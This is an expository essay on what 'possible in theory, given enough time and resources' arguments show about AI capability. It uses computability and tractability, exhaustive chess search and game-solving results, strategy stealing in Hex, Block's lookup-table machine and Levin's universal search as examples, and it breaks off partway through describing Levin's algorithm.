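# "In theory, given enough time and resources": what such arguments show about AI capability

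## The argument and its terms

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often say that a machine could do some task "in theory, given enough time and resources". Chess is the standard example. The rules force every game to end, so a computer with unlimited time could follow every line of play to its last move and then always choose the move that guarantees the best result against the opponent's best replies (the minimax rule). Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about whether it shows anything about machines that someone could build, and about whether the same reasoning applies to open-ended work such as scientific research.

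Reasoning of this type is an existence argument. It aims to establish that a procedure for a task exists, without a claim that anyone can run the procedure or find it. In steps:

1. The task is well defined: there is a fixed test of whether an output counts as success.
2. Some procedure would complete the task, given enough time and memory.
3. Therefore a machine can do the task.

The conclusion claims more than the premises support. Step 2 is about existence in the mathematical sense, in which the trillionth prime number existed before anyone calculated it. Most listeners take step 3 to be about machines that somebody could own and use. To get from one to the other, the argument needs a further premise that people can find this procedure, or another that does the same job, and can run it on a machine they can build, within a stated limit on time, memory or energy (a resource bound). People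 who use the argument often leave that premise out, and neither of the first two steps supports it.

An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. According to *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, someone with an unbounded solution for chess might still have been 47 years away from a program that worked within the limits of real computers.

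Careful versions of the argument claim less. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that no program could perform some part of cognition, and that no such proof is generally accepted. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI will not eventually match human intelligence. This removes one possible obstacle but does not establish when or how AI would get there.

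Critics answer that an existence argument shows nothing about what anyone can achieve until someone states a concrete algorithm, meaning a procedure complete enough to execute as written. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from claims such as "the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology". The sentence loses nothing, according to the post, because the word was standing in for a procedure that nobody had described.

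Defenders reply that general intelligence, the ability to become competent at many kinds of task not specified in advance, is the ability to find such procedures, so nobody has to supply an algorithm for each task beforehand. The argument still needs the missing premise, which must now hold for the machine that finds the procedures.

### Algorithms, computability and tractability

An algorithm is a finite list of rules that a person or machine can follow step by step without ingenuity. A familiar example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, repeats with the smaller number and the remainder, and stops when the remainder is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives an upper bound of five divisions per decimal digit, so the method takes at most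 about 2,000 divisions for two 400-digit numbers.

A problem is computable if some program solves it and always halts. The definition sets no limit on time or memory and does not depend on which computer runs the program. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed quite different definitions of mechanical calculation, and all of them turned out to cover the same functions. Most researchers accept on this evidence that a Turing machine, an imagined device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, can carry out any algorithm (the Church–Turing thesis).

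A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows slowly enough with the size of the problem to remain practical. Computer scientists usually take this to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps for an input of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. They usually contrast this with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, where adding one to n doubles the number of steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows:

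| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Forty trillion years is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps little when the work grows exponentially. A computer a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times larger in the same time if the work grows as n², but if the work grows as 2ⁿ, it gets only from n = 100 to n = 110.

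Exponential procedures are common because so many problems can be solved by brute force, which means trying every candidate in turn without using the structure of the problem to skip any. A task that brute force cannot finish may still have a fast algorithm. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) recounts a case from 1965. In its example, 30 people have to share double rooms, 100 of the possible pairs would get along, and the task is to fill as many rooms as possible. Mathematicians already had a well-developed theory of when a perfect pairing exists, but their methods gave no way to find one except brute force, which here means checking up to 2¹⁰⁰ sets of pairs. Jack Edmonds then published an algorithm whose running time grows as the square of the number of people times the number of pairs, which is 90,000 in this example, ignoring constant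 factors. A critic of existence arguments can point out that knowing a solution existed was of little use before Edmonds, while a defender can answer that the fast algorithm existed before anyone found it.

All these running times refer to the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. Mole (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity* that theorists prefer it because anyone can make selected instances of a hard problem easy by storing precomputed answers in a table, so easy instances reveal little about the problem. The worst case can also mislead, and Mole gives Tetris as an example. Planning the best play for a known sequence of blocks is hard in the worst case, and so is approximating it. But the proof uses sequences built to encode difficult logic puzzles, so it has no bearing on how well a player or a program can do with the random blocks of an actual game.

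### Why polynomial time is only a rough guide to cost

Taken literally, equating "polynomial" with "practical" is wrong, because some exponential-time algorithms are practical and some polynomial-time ones are not. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At n = 100, the first, which is exponential, needs about one step, while the second, which is polynomial, needs 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A large constant factor can also make a polynomial-time algorithm impractical. *Ideas Behind Kolmogorov Complexity and Related Kolmogorov's Ideas about The Physical Impossibility* gives the example of an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of its input, with a constant of 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Even on an input of length one, it would outlast the universe.

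Theorists keep the measure for two kinds of reason. One is convenience. A polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time, and moving a program between ordinary kinds of computer changes its running time by a polynomial factor at most. (Quantum computers may be an exception: they can factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows an ordinary algorithm that does.)

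The other reason is that, in practice, very large exponents hardly ever turn up in problems that people care about. Ladha and colleagues follow several problems through the decades and find that each time, getting from brute force to any polynomial algorithm took a new idea, after which the exponent fell fairly quickly. The first polynomial algorithm for breaking a polynomial into factors, from 1982, took about n⁸ steps in the worst case, and the best now takes about n³. At n = 100 and a billion steps a second, ignoring constants, the first would take almost four months and the second a thousandth of a second. They say that this pattern is an observation about research, not a theorem. *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) offers the same defence, that the universe "seems kind" where natural problems are concerned, and notes that the measure was controversial when Edmonds and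 Alan Cobham proposed it.

*A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) offers a more useful reading of hardness results for disputes about a particular machine. It treats a hardness result as a limit on the size of the instances that a finite system can solve comfortably. The limit depends on the problem, and it may be much higher if some feature of the instances stays small. In Mole's example, checking whether a set of sentences is consistent can be infeasible in general but easy for any set small enough to fit in a person's working memory. Calling a problem "intractable" therefore does not settle whether a machine can do a job, which also depends on the size of the job and the time and resources available.

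### Five things that "possible in theory" can mean

The weakest claim is that a task involves no contradiction. Even this is false of a program that prints the largest prime number, since there is no largest prime. But there is no contradiction in a device that correctly reports, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever, because every program does one or the other and so the right answers exist.

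A stronger claim is that the task is computable, and assuming enough time and resources does not always establish this. One counterexample is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it. If a program H always gave the right answer, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. D would run forever if H answered "stops", and stop if H answered "runs forever". When D is given its own text, its behaviour makes H's answer wrong in either case, so H cannot exist, however much time and memory are available. The proof still allows programs that judge many particular cases correctly, but not one that is right about all of them.

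Computability is a demanding requirement for infinite families of questions but an almost trivial one for finite families. Aaronson gives the example of a table that lists every possible conversation between two people, up to a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits, with the reply that one of them would give next. Because the table is finite, a program could imitate that person by looking up replies in it. The table would not fit in the observable universe, since the number of its rows could have some thirty billion billion digits. Aaronson concludes that if something fundamental prevents computers from conversing like people, computability theory is the wrong place to look for it. By the same reasoning, step 2 of the existence argument holds automatically for any task with finitely many possible inputs and a right answer for each, which is why that step establishes so little.

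The next claim is that physics allows the task. Ladha and colleagues contrast a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy forbids, with unbaking a cake, which no law forbids but which would seem to need an infeasible amount of energy. This distinction blurs when a task needs more resources than the universe contains. For questions about machines, it makes sense to count the limits on matter and time in the observable universe as part of physics. Printing every possible 400-page book is then physically impossible, even though it is computable by a very short program.

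Where one procedure fails at this point, another may still succeed at the same task. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the search for a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system. Brute force must check about 2ⁿ strings, and Aaronson notes that at n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished. But Gödel saw that nobody had shown brute force to be the best method, and nobody has shown it since.

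A claim that a computation is feasible in practice specifies the resources available. The computer in the table above would take 40 trillion years to list every string of 100 zeros and ones. A trillion such computers could share the work and finish in about 40 years, which is physically possible but beyond any ordinary budget. Sometimes feasibility also depends on what the computation is for. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a machine that has 10²⁷ combinations to check and checks 10¹⁸ a second. It would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which is far too long for a chess game but perhaps tolerable for a space probe.

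The strongest claim is that people or their machines can find a practical procedure with a practical amount of searching. Exhaustive search in chess does not qualify, because people have found the procedure but cannot run it. In other cases, a procedure would be easy to run but nobody can find it. Nobody knows the prime factors of certain 400-digit numbers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could currently find them with any available equipment. A two-line program that prints the factors at once exists for each of these numbers, but nobody knows which program it is. Aaronson reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program that converses like a person might likewise exist, while the search for it takes exponential resources. This is speculation, and guesses about what people will fail to find have a mixed record. In 1965, Cobham mentioned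 testing whether a number is prime as a possible example of an infeasible problem, but a polynomial-time test appeared in the early 2000s.

Each of these claims implies all the weaker ones, provided that physics allows only what is computable. If someone can discover a practical procedure, then a practical procedure exists, and physics allows whatever people can do in practice. The assumption that physics allows only what is computable is a thesis about the world, not a theorem. The best-known argument for it comes from Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's. He assumed that a bounded region of space holds only finitely many distinguishable parts and that no influence travels instantaneously. He then proved that a Turing machine can simulate any discrete mechanical device that obeys principles based on these two limits. His proof does not cover devices that work with continuous quantities.

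None of the implications holds in reverse, as the halting problem, the library of 400-page books, the list of strings and the 400-digit numbers show in turn. The existence argument therefore establishes only computability, but its conclusion, in ordinary speech, implies that someone can find the procedure and has the resources to run it. How much more than computability can be claimed for perfect chess by exhaustive search depends on the number of positions to search.

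## Exhaustive search in chess

Minimax is easiest to follow in a game that lasts two moves. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The table gives the nine possible results from White's point of view.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Result White can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | draw | win | draw |
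| B | loss | win | win | loss |
| C | draw | loss | win | loss |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the worst result in its row. White therefore plays A, and the game ends in a draw, even though White wins in five of the nine endings.

In a longer game, the calculation starts from the final positions and works backwards one move at a time. At White's turns it takes the best value for White, and at Black's turns the worst for White. Casselman's *Looking ahead* describes this method for tic-tac-toe, which has fewer than a million possible sequences of moves. A computer can search them all in moments, and the result is that neither player can force a win.

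Exhaustive search works for any finite game that has no element of chance and hides nothing from either player. Plus Magazine's *Practice makes perfect* gives these features as the reason perfect chess is "theoretically possible".

### Zermelo's theorem and the rules that end a game

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first formal result of this kind in 1913. According to the modern form of his theorem, in any chess position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The starting position therefore has a fixed result under perfect play, although nobody knows which of the three it is.

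Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no argument in it that works backwards from the end of the game, although textbooks often credit him with one. Zermelo assumed that the number of positions was finite, but he allowed endless games and counted them as draws. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a winning player might need, and he claimed that it was never more than the number of positions. Dénes König pointed out a gap in the proof in 1927, and László Kalmár then proved a more general version of the claim.

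Kalmár's description of the winning positions can be turned into a procedure for listing them. The list starts with the positions in which White has just given checkmate. The procedure then adds every position where White is to move and can reach one already on the list, and every position where Black is to move and every legal move leads to one on the list. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add, which must happen because the number of positions is finite. The list then holds every position that White can win. A second list, made in the same way, holds every position that Black can win, and all other positions are draws.

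This procedure finishes even if some games never end, but a search that follows every line of play to its last move finishes only if every line has a last move. That depends on the drawing rules, and the best-known of them, the fifty-move rule, does not guarantee it. Under Article 9 of the International Chess Federation's current laws, in force since January 2023 (FIDE, 2022), a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time. If nobody claims a draw, play continues, but the game ends automatically after 75 such moves by each side or when the same position has occurred five times.

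Labelle notes in *The longest possible chess game* that before the automatic draw rules of 2014, two players who never claimed a draw could have played forever. He calculates that a game can now last at most 8,848.5 moves. Only a capture or a pawn move restarts the count of 75 moves, and a game can have at most 96 pawn moves and 30 captures. For the pawns to get past one another, at least eight of the captures must also be pawn moves. That leaves 118 restarts, or 8,850 moves, and changing which side makes the restarting move reduces the total by one and a half.

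The theorem doesn't help a player choose a move. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described it as being "of the nature of an existence theorem", since no practical method was known for telling which of the three cases a position belongs to. Shannon gave an even purer example: if the rules allowed players to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position that White had. White had no winning move there, so Black has none either. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show White how to play for the draw.

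### What exhaustive search would cost

Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves on each side then has 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The correct figure is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, so his lower bound is true but far too low.

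Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰, often quoted as the number of possible chess games, is an estimate for games of ordinary length. Labelle puts the number of games that the rules allow between 10²⁹²⁴¹ and 10³⁴⁰⁸², so a search that followed every line to its end would be far larger than Shannon's estimate suggests.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a search skip many lines without risk of missing the best move. In the table above, White has looked at all three replies to A and knows that A guarantees a draw. The first reply to B leads to a loss, so B cannot be better than A, and White can skip the other two replies to B. The first reply to C leads to a draw, so C cannot be better than A either. White needs only five of the nine results to choose a move.

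Proving that a position is a draw takes only two plans, one that keeps White from losing and one that keeps Black from losing. White's plan needs only one move at each of White's turns, but must cover every reply by Black. With b moves available at each turn and a game of d turns, it covers about b^(d/2) of the b^d possible lines. Black's plan covers the same number, and the two plans have one line in common. Alpha-beta pruning can therefore examine as few as 2b^(d/2) − 1 lines, which is five for the table above. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore included this best case in their 1975 analysis of the method.

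For chess, this reduces 10¹²⁰ lines to about 10⁶⁰, ignoring the factor of two. Even this reduction requires the program to always examine the best move first, and a program that could do that would hardly need to search.

Searching positions takes less computation than searching lines, because many lines lead to the same position. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" with the right move for every position, and estimated that it would need about 10⁴³ entries. As *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames* points out, his formula includes some illegal positions and leaves out positions that arise after captures and promotions. The computer scientist John Tromp gives a better estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴* (2025). He started from a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements that includes every legal position, drew two million at random and, with help from others,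 checked whether a real game could lead to each. About 5.5 per cent were legal, which gives 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a margin of error below one per cent.

The table below compares the three searches. The last column assumes a trillion computers that each check a billion items a second.

| Items to check | Number | Time at one per microsecond | Time with a trillion computers |
|---|---|---|---|
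| Lines of play, Shannon's estimate | 10¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years | 3 × 10⁹¹ years |
| The same lines with the best possible pruning | 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ years | 3 × 10³¹ years |
| Legal positions, Tromp's estimate | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.5 × 10³¹ years | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ years |

Even the shortest of these times is about a million times the age of the universe. Storage looks like a smaller obstacle. If one silicon atom could hold the entry for one position, the whole table would weigh about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, roughly a three-thousandth of the Moon's mass. So physics does not obviously rule out a complete table for chess, whereas it does rule out Aaronson's table of conversations. Still, no one could build the chess table with any foreseeable technology.

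### Whether a shortcut could exist

A game with a large number of possible moves is not necessarily hard. Fraenkel (2006) illustrates this with Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. A moderately sized game of Nim has more possible moves than chess, yet a short calculation with binary numbers gives a winning move whenever there is one. A similarly short method could conceivably exist for chess. Fraenkel thinks this unlikely, mainly because of a theorem that he and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981.

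The theorem is that chess on an n by n board is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that some program can solve in time exponential in a fixed power of the problem's size. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Theorists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so n by n chess cannot have one either. Fraenkel (2002) calls this "a provable intractability" in *Combinatorial Games*. Most hardness results are weaker because they depend on the unproven assumption that certain well-studied problems have no fast algorithm.

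*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) summarises the two halves of the proof. Brute force solves the problem in exponential time, which puts it in EXPTIME. To show that it is among the hardest problems in that class, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game already known to be EXPTIME-complete, in which two players take turns changing the values of true-or-false variables. They showed how to translate any position of that game into a chess position, with a small group of pieces representing each variable, so that White can force a win exactly when the first player of the logic game can.

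These chess positions are very different from those in normal play. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey by Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn, each side has one king and no knights, and the numbers of the other pieces grow with the board. The pieces can start in any arrangement. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) adds that when White cannot win, Black avoids losing by repeating positions.

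The theorem also assumes no limit on moves without a capture or pawn move. If such a limit kept games to polynomial length, a program could search them with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that such problems always need exponential time. The theorem does not apply directly to the ordinary board, which has a finite number of positions and therefore a finite table of answers. It is good evidence that no neat general rule for perfect chess exists, but it does not show how much computation solving the 8 by 8 game would take.

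### Games that people have solved

Checkers shows how far a practical search can go. It has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and on an n by n board it is EXPTIME-complete too. Yet in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer, which had begun work in 1989, announced that the ordinary game is a draw with perfect play. The team worked backwards to find the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the start of the game until it reached positions it had already valued. The proof needed only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million, because it had to show only that each side can avoid losing from the start. It does not give the best move in every position that could arise, which would require much more work.

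Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. In a 2023 preprint, Hiroki Takizawa claimed that it is also a draw, based on a long computation with an adapted version of an existing Othello program. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that Othello on an n by n board is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In both games, the difficulty of the general problem did not prevent researchers from solving the board that people play on.

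In chess, the backward method has been feasible only near the end of the game. Endgame tablebases, built by much the same procedure as the lists described above, give the value of every position with a small number of pieces. They are complete for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, but cover only some types of eight-piece endings.

| Game | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess with seven pieces or fewer | about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | value of every position known |
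| Checkers | about 5 × 10²⁰ | a draw (2007) |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | a draw, according to a 2023 preprint |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | unknown |

Adding a seventh piece multiplied the number of positions in the tables by more than a hundred, and a full game starts with 32 pieces. The tables also contain wins that no person would have found. In one seven-piece ending, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to make a capture. Under the 75-move rule that ending is a draw, so the drawing rules affect the value of some positions as well as the length of games.

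### How computers came to play strong chess

Shannon concluded from his figures that perfect chess was "quite impractical". Merely legal chess was trivial, so he aimed between the two and set out to design a program that would play about as well as a good human. His method uses minimax but looks only a few moves ahead. Most lines have not finished by then, so the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for White.

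Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, then subtracts Black's total, calculated the same way. These are rules of thumb from chess books, and Shannon noted that there are probably exceptions to all of them. He worked through a small tree of the same shape as the table at the start of this section, with estimated scores in place of final results. White's three moves were worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so the program would choose the first.

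Shannon expected the simplest version to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. It would also misjudge any position in the middle of an exchange, where one side is briefly a queen ahead. He proposed that the program follow captures and checks until the position became quiet, and ignore pointless moves. Human players are far more selective than that. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which Shannon cites, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

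Alpha-beta pruning, which is not in Shannon's paper, made deeper searches practical. In the best case it would cut his billion evaluations to about 54,000, which would take a twentieth of a second. Reducing the number of evaluations to roughly its square root makes little difference to the prospects of perfect play, but it lets a program look up to twice as far ahead in the same time. Programs cannot order their moves perfectly, as the best case requires, but they get much of the benefit by first trying captures and moves that looked good in a shallower search.

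Progress from there took decades, and *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) gives the main dates. Programs were beating club players in the 1960s. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978 by 4.5 to 1.5. A program reached a master's rating in 1981, and in 1988 the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5.

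Regan notes that by 1980 people in the field regarded "brute force" as the dominant approach, by which they meant searching widely and quickly with little knowledge of chess, not trying every candidate. Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, so in three minutes it could examine at most 36 billion, fewer than one in 10³⁴ of the legal positions in chess. With 30 moves available at each turn, a search of that size reaches seven turns ahead without pruning and nearly fourteen with ideal pruning. Deep Blue followed forcing lines further, and relied on an elaborate evaluation function, a library of openings and endgame tables. Later programs such as AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from games they played against themselves.

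Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰ lines concerns perfect play, so it could not show in 1950 that computers would never beat the best human players. To beat Kasparov, a program had to make fewer serious mistakes than Kasparov, who could not search every line either. Edgar Allan Poe had confused the two tasks in the 1830s when, as Shannon points out, he assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins. In checkers and Othello, too, programs reached championship level well before anyone claimed to have solved the game. The checkers program Chinook took a world championship title in 1994, 13 years before Schaeffer's team solved checkers, and an Othello program beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997, 26 years before Takizawa's claim to have solved Othello.

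But it would have been just as wrong to predict Deep Blue from the fact that exhaustive search would play perfectly. Exhaustive search did contribute minimax to practical programs, but it could not show that a search cut off after a few moves would play well. That depends on whether anyone can judge an unfinished game, and games differ greatly in how easy this is. Fraenkel observes that even a novice can look at a chess position and get some feeling for who is ahead, while a Nim player who does not know the theory may have no idea who is ahead even two moves before losing.

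Exhaustive search would play chess, Nim and Go perfectly, so its existence doesn't show which of these games a program can play well with a shallow search and a rough estimate. Shannon's plan of combining the two worked for chess, but Go programs built on it stayed weaker than good amateurs for decades, largely because nobody could write an evaluation function that worked.

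## Algorithms that exist but cannot be used

Critics of existence arguments ask for a concrete algorithm, but chess shows that anyone can meet this demand without contributing anything. With perfect play, the starting position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. One of these three programs therefore prints the right answer:

- print "White wins"
- print "Black wins"
- print "draw"

Each program fits on one line and finishes immediately. Someone who writes down all three has certainly written one that reports the value of chess, but knows no more about chess than before. The same trick works for any question with a single fixed answer, such as whether a particular unproved conjecture is true.

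Nobody has a reason to trust one program over the other two, so the critic has to ask for an algorithm that somebody can identify as correct. Exhaustive search meets this stricter demand, because anyone can prove that it gives the right answer, but it takes too long to finish for anyone to use it.

Aaronson finds the same problem in the idea of a "known" prime number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. No mathematician would accept "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" as a new record, even though the phrase picks out exactly one number and a program could find it by testing larger numbers in turn. There is even a limit on how long the program would take, since there is always a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double. Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in how much computation is needed. People know a fast algorithm that writes out the digits of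 2ᵏ − 1 for any k, but they know no similarly fast algorithm that is certain to find the next prime after it. On this account, whether someone knows an answer depends partly on how much work their procedure for finding it needs.

### A winning strategy that the proof does not give

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, often 11 by 11. Each player tries to connect one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so the game cannot end in a draw. The mathematician John Nash proved that the player who moves first can always win. His argument, known as strategy stealing, runs as follows:

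1. There are no draws, so one of the two players can force a win.
2. Suppose that it is the second player, who has a winning strategy S.
3. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and pretend to be the second player. From then on the first player follows S, with the colours swapped and the board reflected.
4. If S ever calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player puts a stone on any other empty cell and ignores that one instead.
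5. An extra stone never harms its owner, so the first player wins. But both players cannot win the same game, so S does not exist, and it must be the first player who can force a win.

The proof does not give even the first move of the winning strategy. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) describes 11 by 11 Hex as "ultra-weakly solved", meaning that people know who wins but not how. Shannon used the same kind of reasoning to argue that White could always get at least a draw if chess allowed passing.

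Minimax also applies to Hex, so a concrete algorithm for the winning strategy exists. But each of the 121 cells can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, which allows up to 5 × 10⁵⁷ arrangements, far more than the number of legal chess positions. The open problems listed in *Playing Games with Algorithms* include finding a compact description of the winning strategy that a program could use in polynomial time.

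Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, investigated whether strategy-stealing proofs like Nash's can be used in general to find a good move. They begin with a simple way to construct games where this is not possible. In any game without draws, one side can force a win. If the first player may choose which side to play, the first player can therefore force a win, but choosing the right side means solving the original game. Similarly, a chess player who may choose a colour can always get at least a draw, but knowing this does not help them choose.

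That example is contrived, so they also studied games more like Hex, in which players take turns claiming items and the first to complete a winning set wins. They proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even when draws are impossible and the first player therefore has a winning move.

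The proof starts from a partly filled Hex board with Red to move. Deciding who wins from such a position is PSPACE-complete. The proof then builds a new game from two copies of the board and two tokens, r and b. A player wins by holding both tokens, by holding r and completing Red's chain on either board, or by holding b and completing Blue's chain on both boards. Strategy stealing shows that the first player can win. But taking b is the winning first move if Blue can win from the original position, and a losing one if Red can. A fast method for finding winning first moves would therefore also quickly determine who wins from any Hex position.

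The theorem applies to a broad class of games, but it does not show that a winning opening move on an empty Hex board is hard to find. Bodwin and Grossman note that a skilled player might win from the start without meeting any of the hard positions. Their result does show that this style of proof can guarantee that a winning move exists without making it any easier to find.

### Conversation from a stored table

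In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse without thinking. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block argued that such a machine would behave like an intelligent person without being intelligent, so intelligence must depend on how a system produces its behaviour.

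A complete table would need an entry for every possible conversation. With 30 symbols, including the space, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible conversations of 1,000 characters, which is little more than a minute of talk. At one entry per atom, the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could hold a table only for conversations of up to 54 characters.

Most of these entries would be gibberish, and a real table could leave them out. van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, try to allow for this. They count sequences of 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,024, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰, and assume that ordinary text can be compressed to a quarter of its length. They then divide the number of entries by four, but that is the wrong correction. If text compresses to a quarter of its length, the number of sensible sequences is about the fourth root of the total, here 2¹²⁵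 or 4 × 10³⁷. That is a hopeless number to write down, but it is not larger than the number of particles in the universe, as they claim. The same correction makes much less difference to a longer conversation:

| Characters | All possible sequences | Sensible sequences, if text compresses to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ | 8 × 10³⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁴⁷⁷ | 2 × 10³⁶⁹ |

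The last column is only a rough guide, especially for very short texts, but a table for 1,000 characters is far beyond what is physically possible.

Even with enough space, someone would have to fill the table. If eight billion people had each written one entry a second since the Big Bang, they would have finished about 3 × 10²⁷ entries. A program could write the entries instead, but it would already have to be able to produce a sensible reply in every situation, so anyone who had it could talk to it directly and would not need the table.

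Chess endgames are different because a short program can fill the table by working backwards from checkmate. Van Emden and Vellino cite a 98,304-entry table from 1977 that gives perfect play for the ending of king and pawn against king. No comparable procedure finds the best reply in a conversation.

Van Emden and Vellino also compare ways of playing the harder ending of king and queen against king and rook. A table needs little processing but about four million entries, while a full search needs little memory but a great deal of processing. Programs that sort positions into types, with a rule or a smaller search for each type, fall between these extremes. They argue that the cheapest computer able to play the ending would run one of these intermediate programs. If they are right, a limit on cost favours programs that use concepts a chess player would recognise, which the table and the full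 search don't need.

Aaronson reports a similar reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could converse in Chinese without understanding it. Searle's critics said his argument seems convincing only because people imagine something like a giant lookup table. They said a program small enough to exist would need ways to represent ideas, to learn and to reason, and it is much less obvious that it would understand nothing. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but does not commit to it.

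Aaronson argues that the table shows human-like conversation is computable, which leaves two options for people who think no computer could ever converse like a person. They can say that the right behaviour would not amount to thought, or they can conjecture that every program with that behaviour needs astronomical resources, either to run or to find. If the conjecture were true, the table would matter, because nothing much better would be possible. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for it and little hope of proving it, since theorists cannot yet prove much simpler conjectures of the same kind.

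Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, so the size of the table does not refute him. But for the same reason, his machine is no evidence about what anyone could build. It fails the demand for a concrete algorithm because, although the instructions for looking up a reply fit in a few lines, nobody can supply the table.

### Levin's search through all programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin published an algorithm that people can write out in full, and that solves problems without any knowledge of how to solve them. It needs only a quick way to check a proposed solution. To find the factors of a number, for example, it needs only to be able to multiply. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

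1. In phase i, take every program shorter than i bits.
2. Run each program p for 2ⁱ × 2^(−length of p) steps.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
4. Stop if the answer is correct. Otherwise, go on to phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

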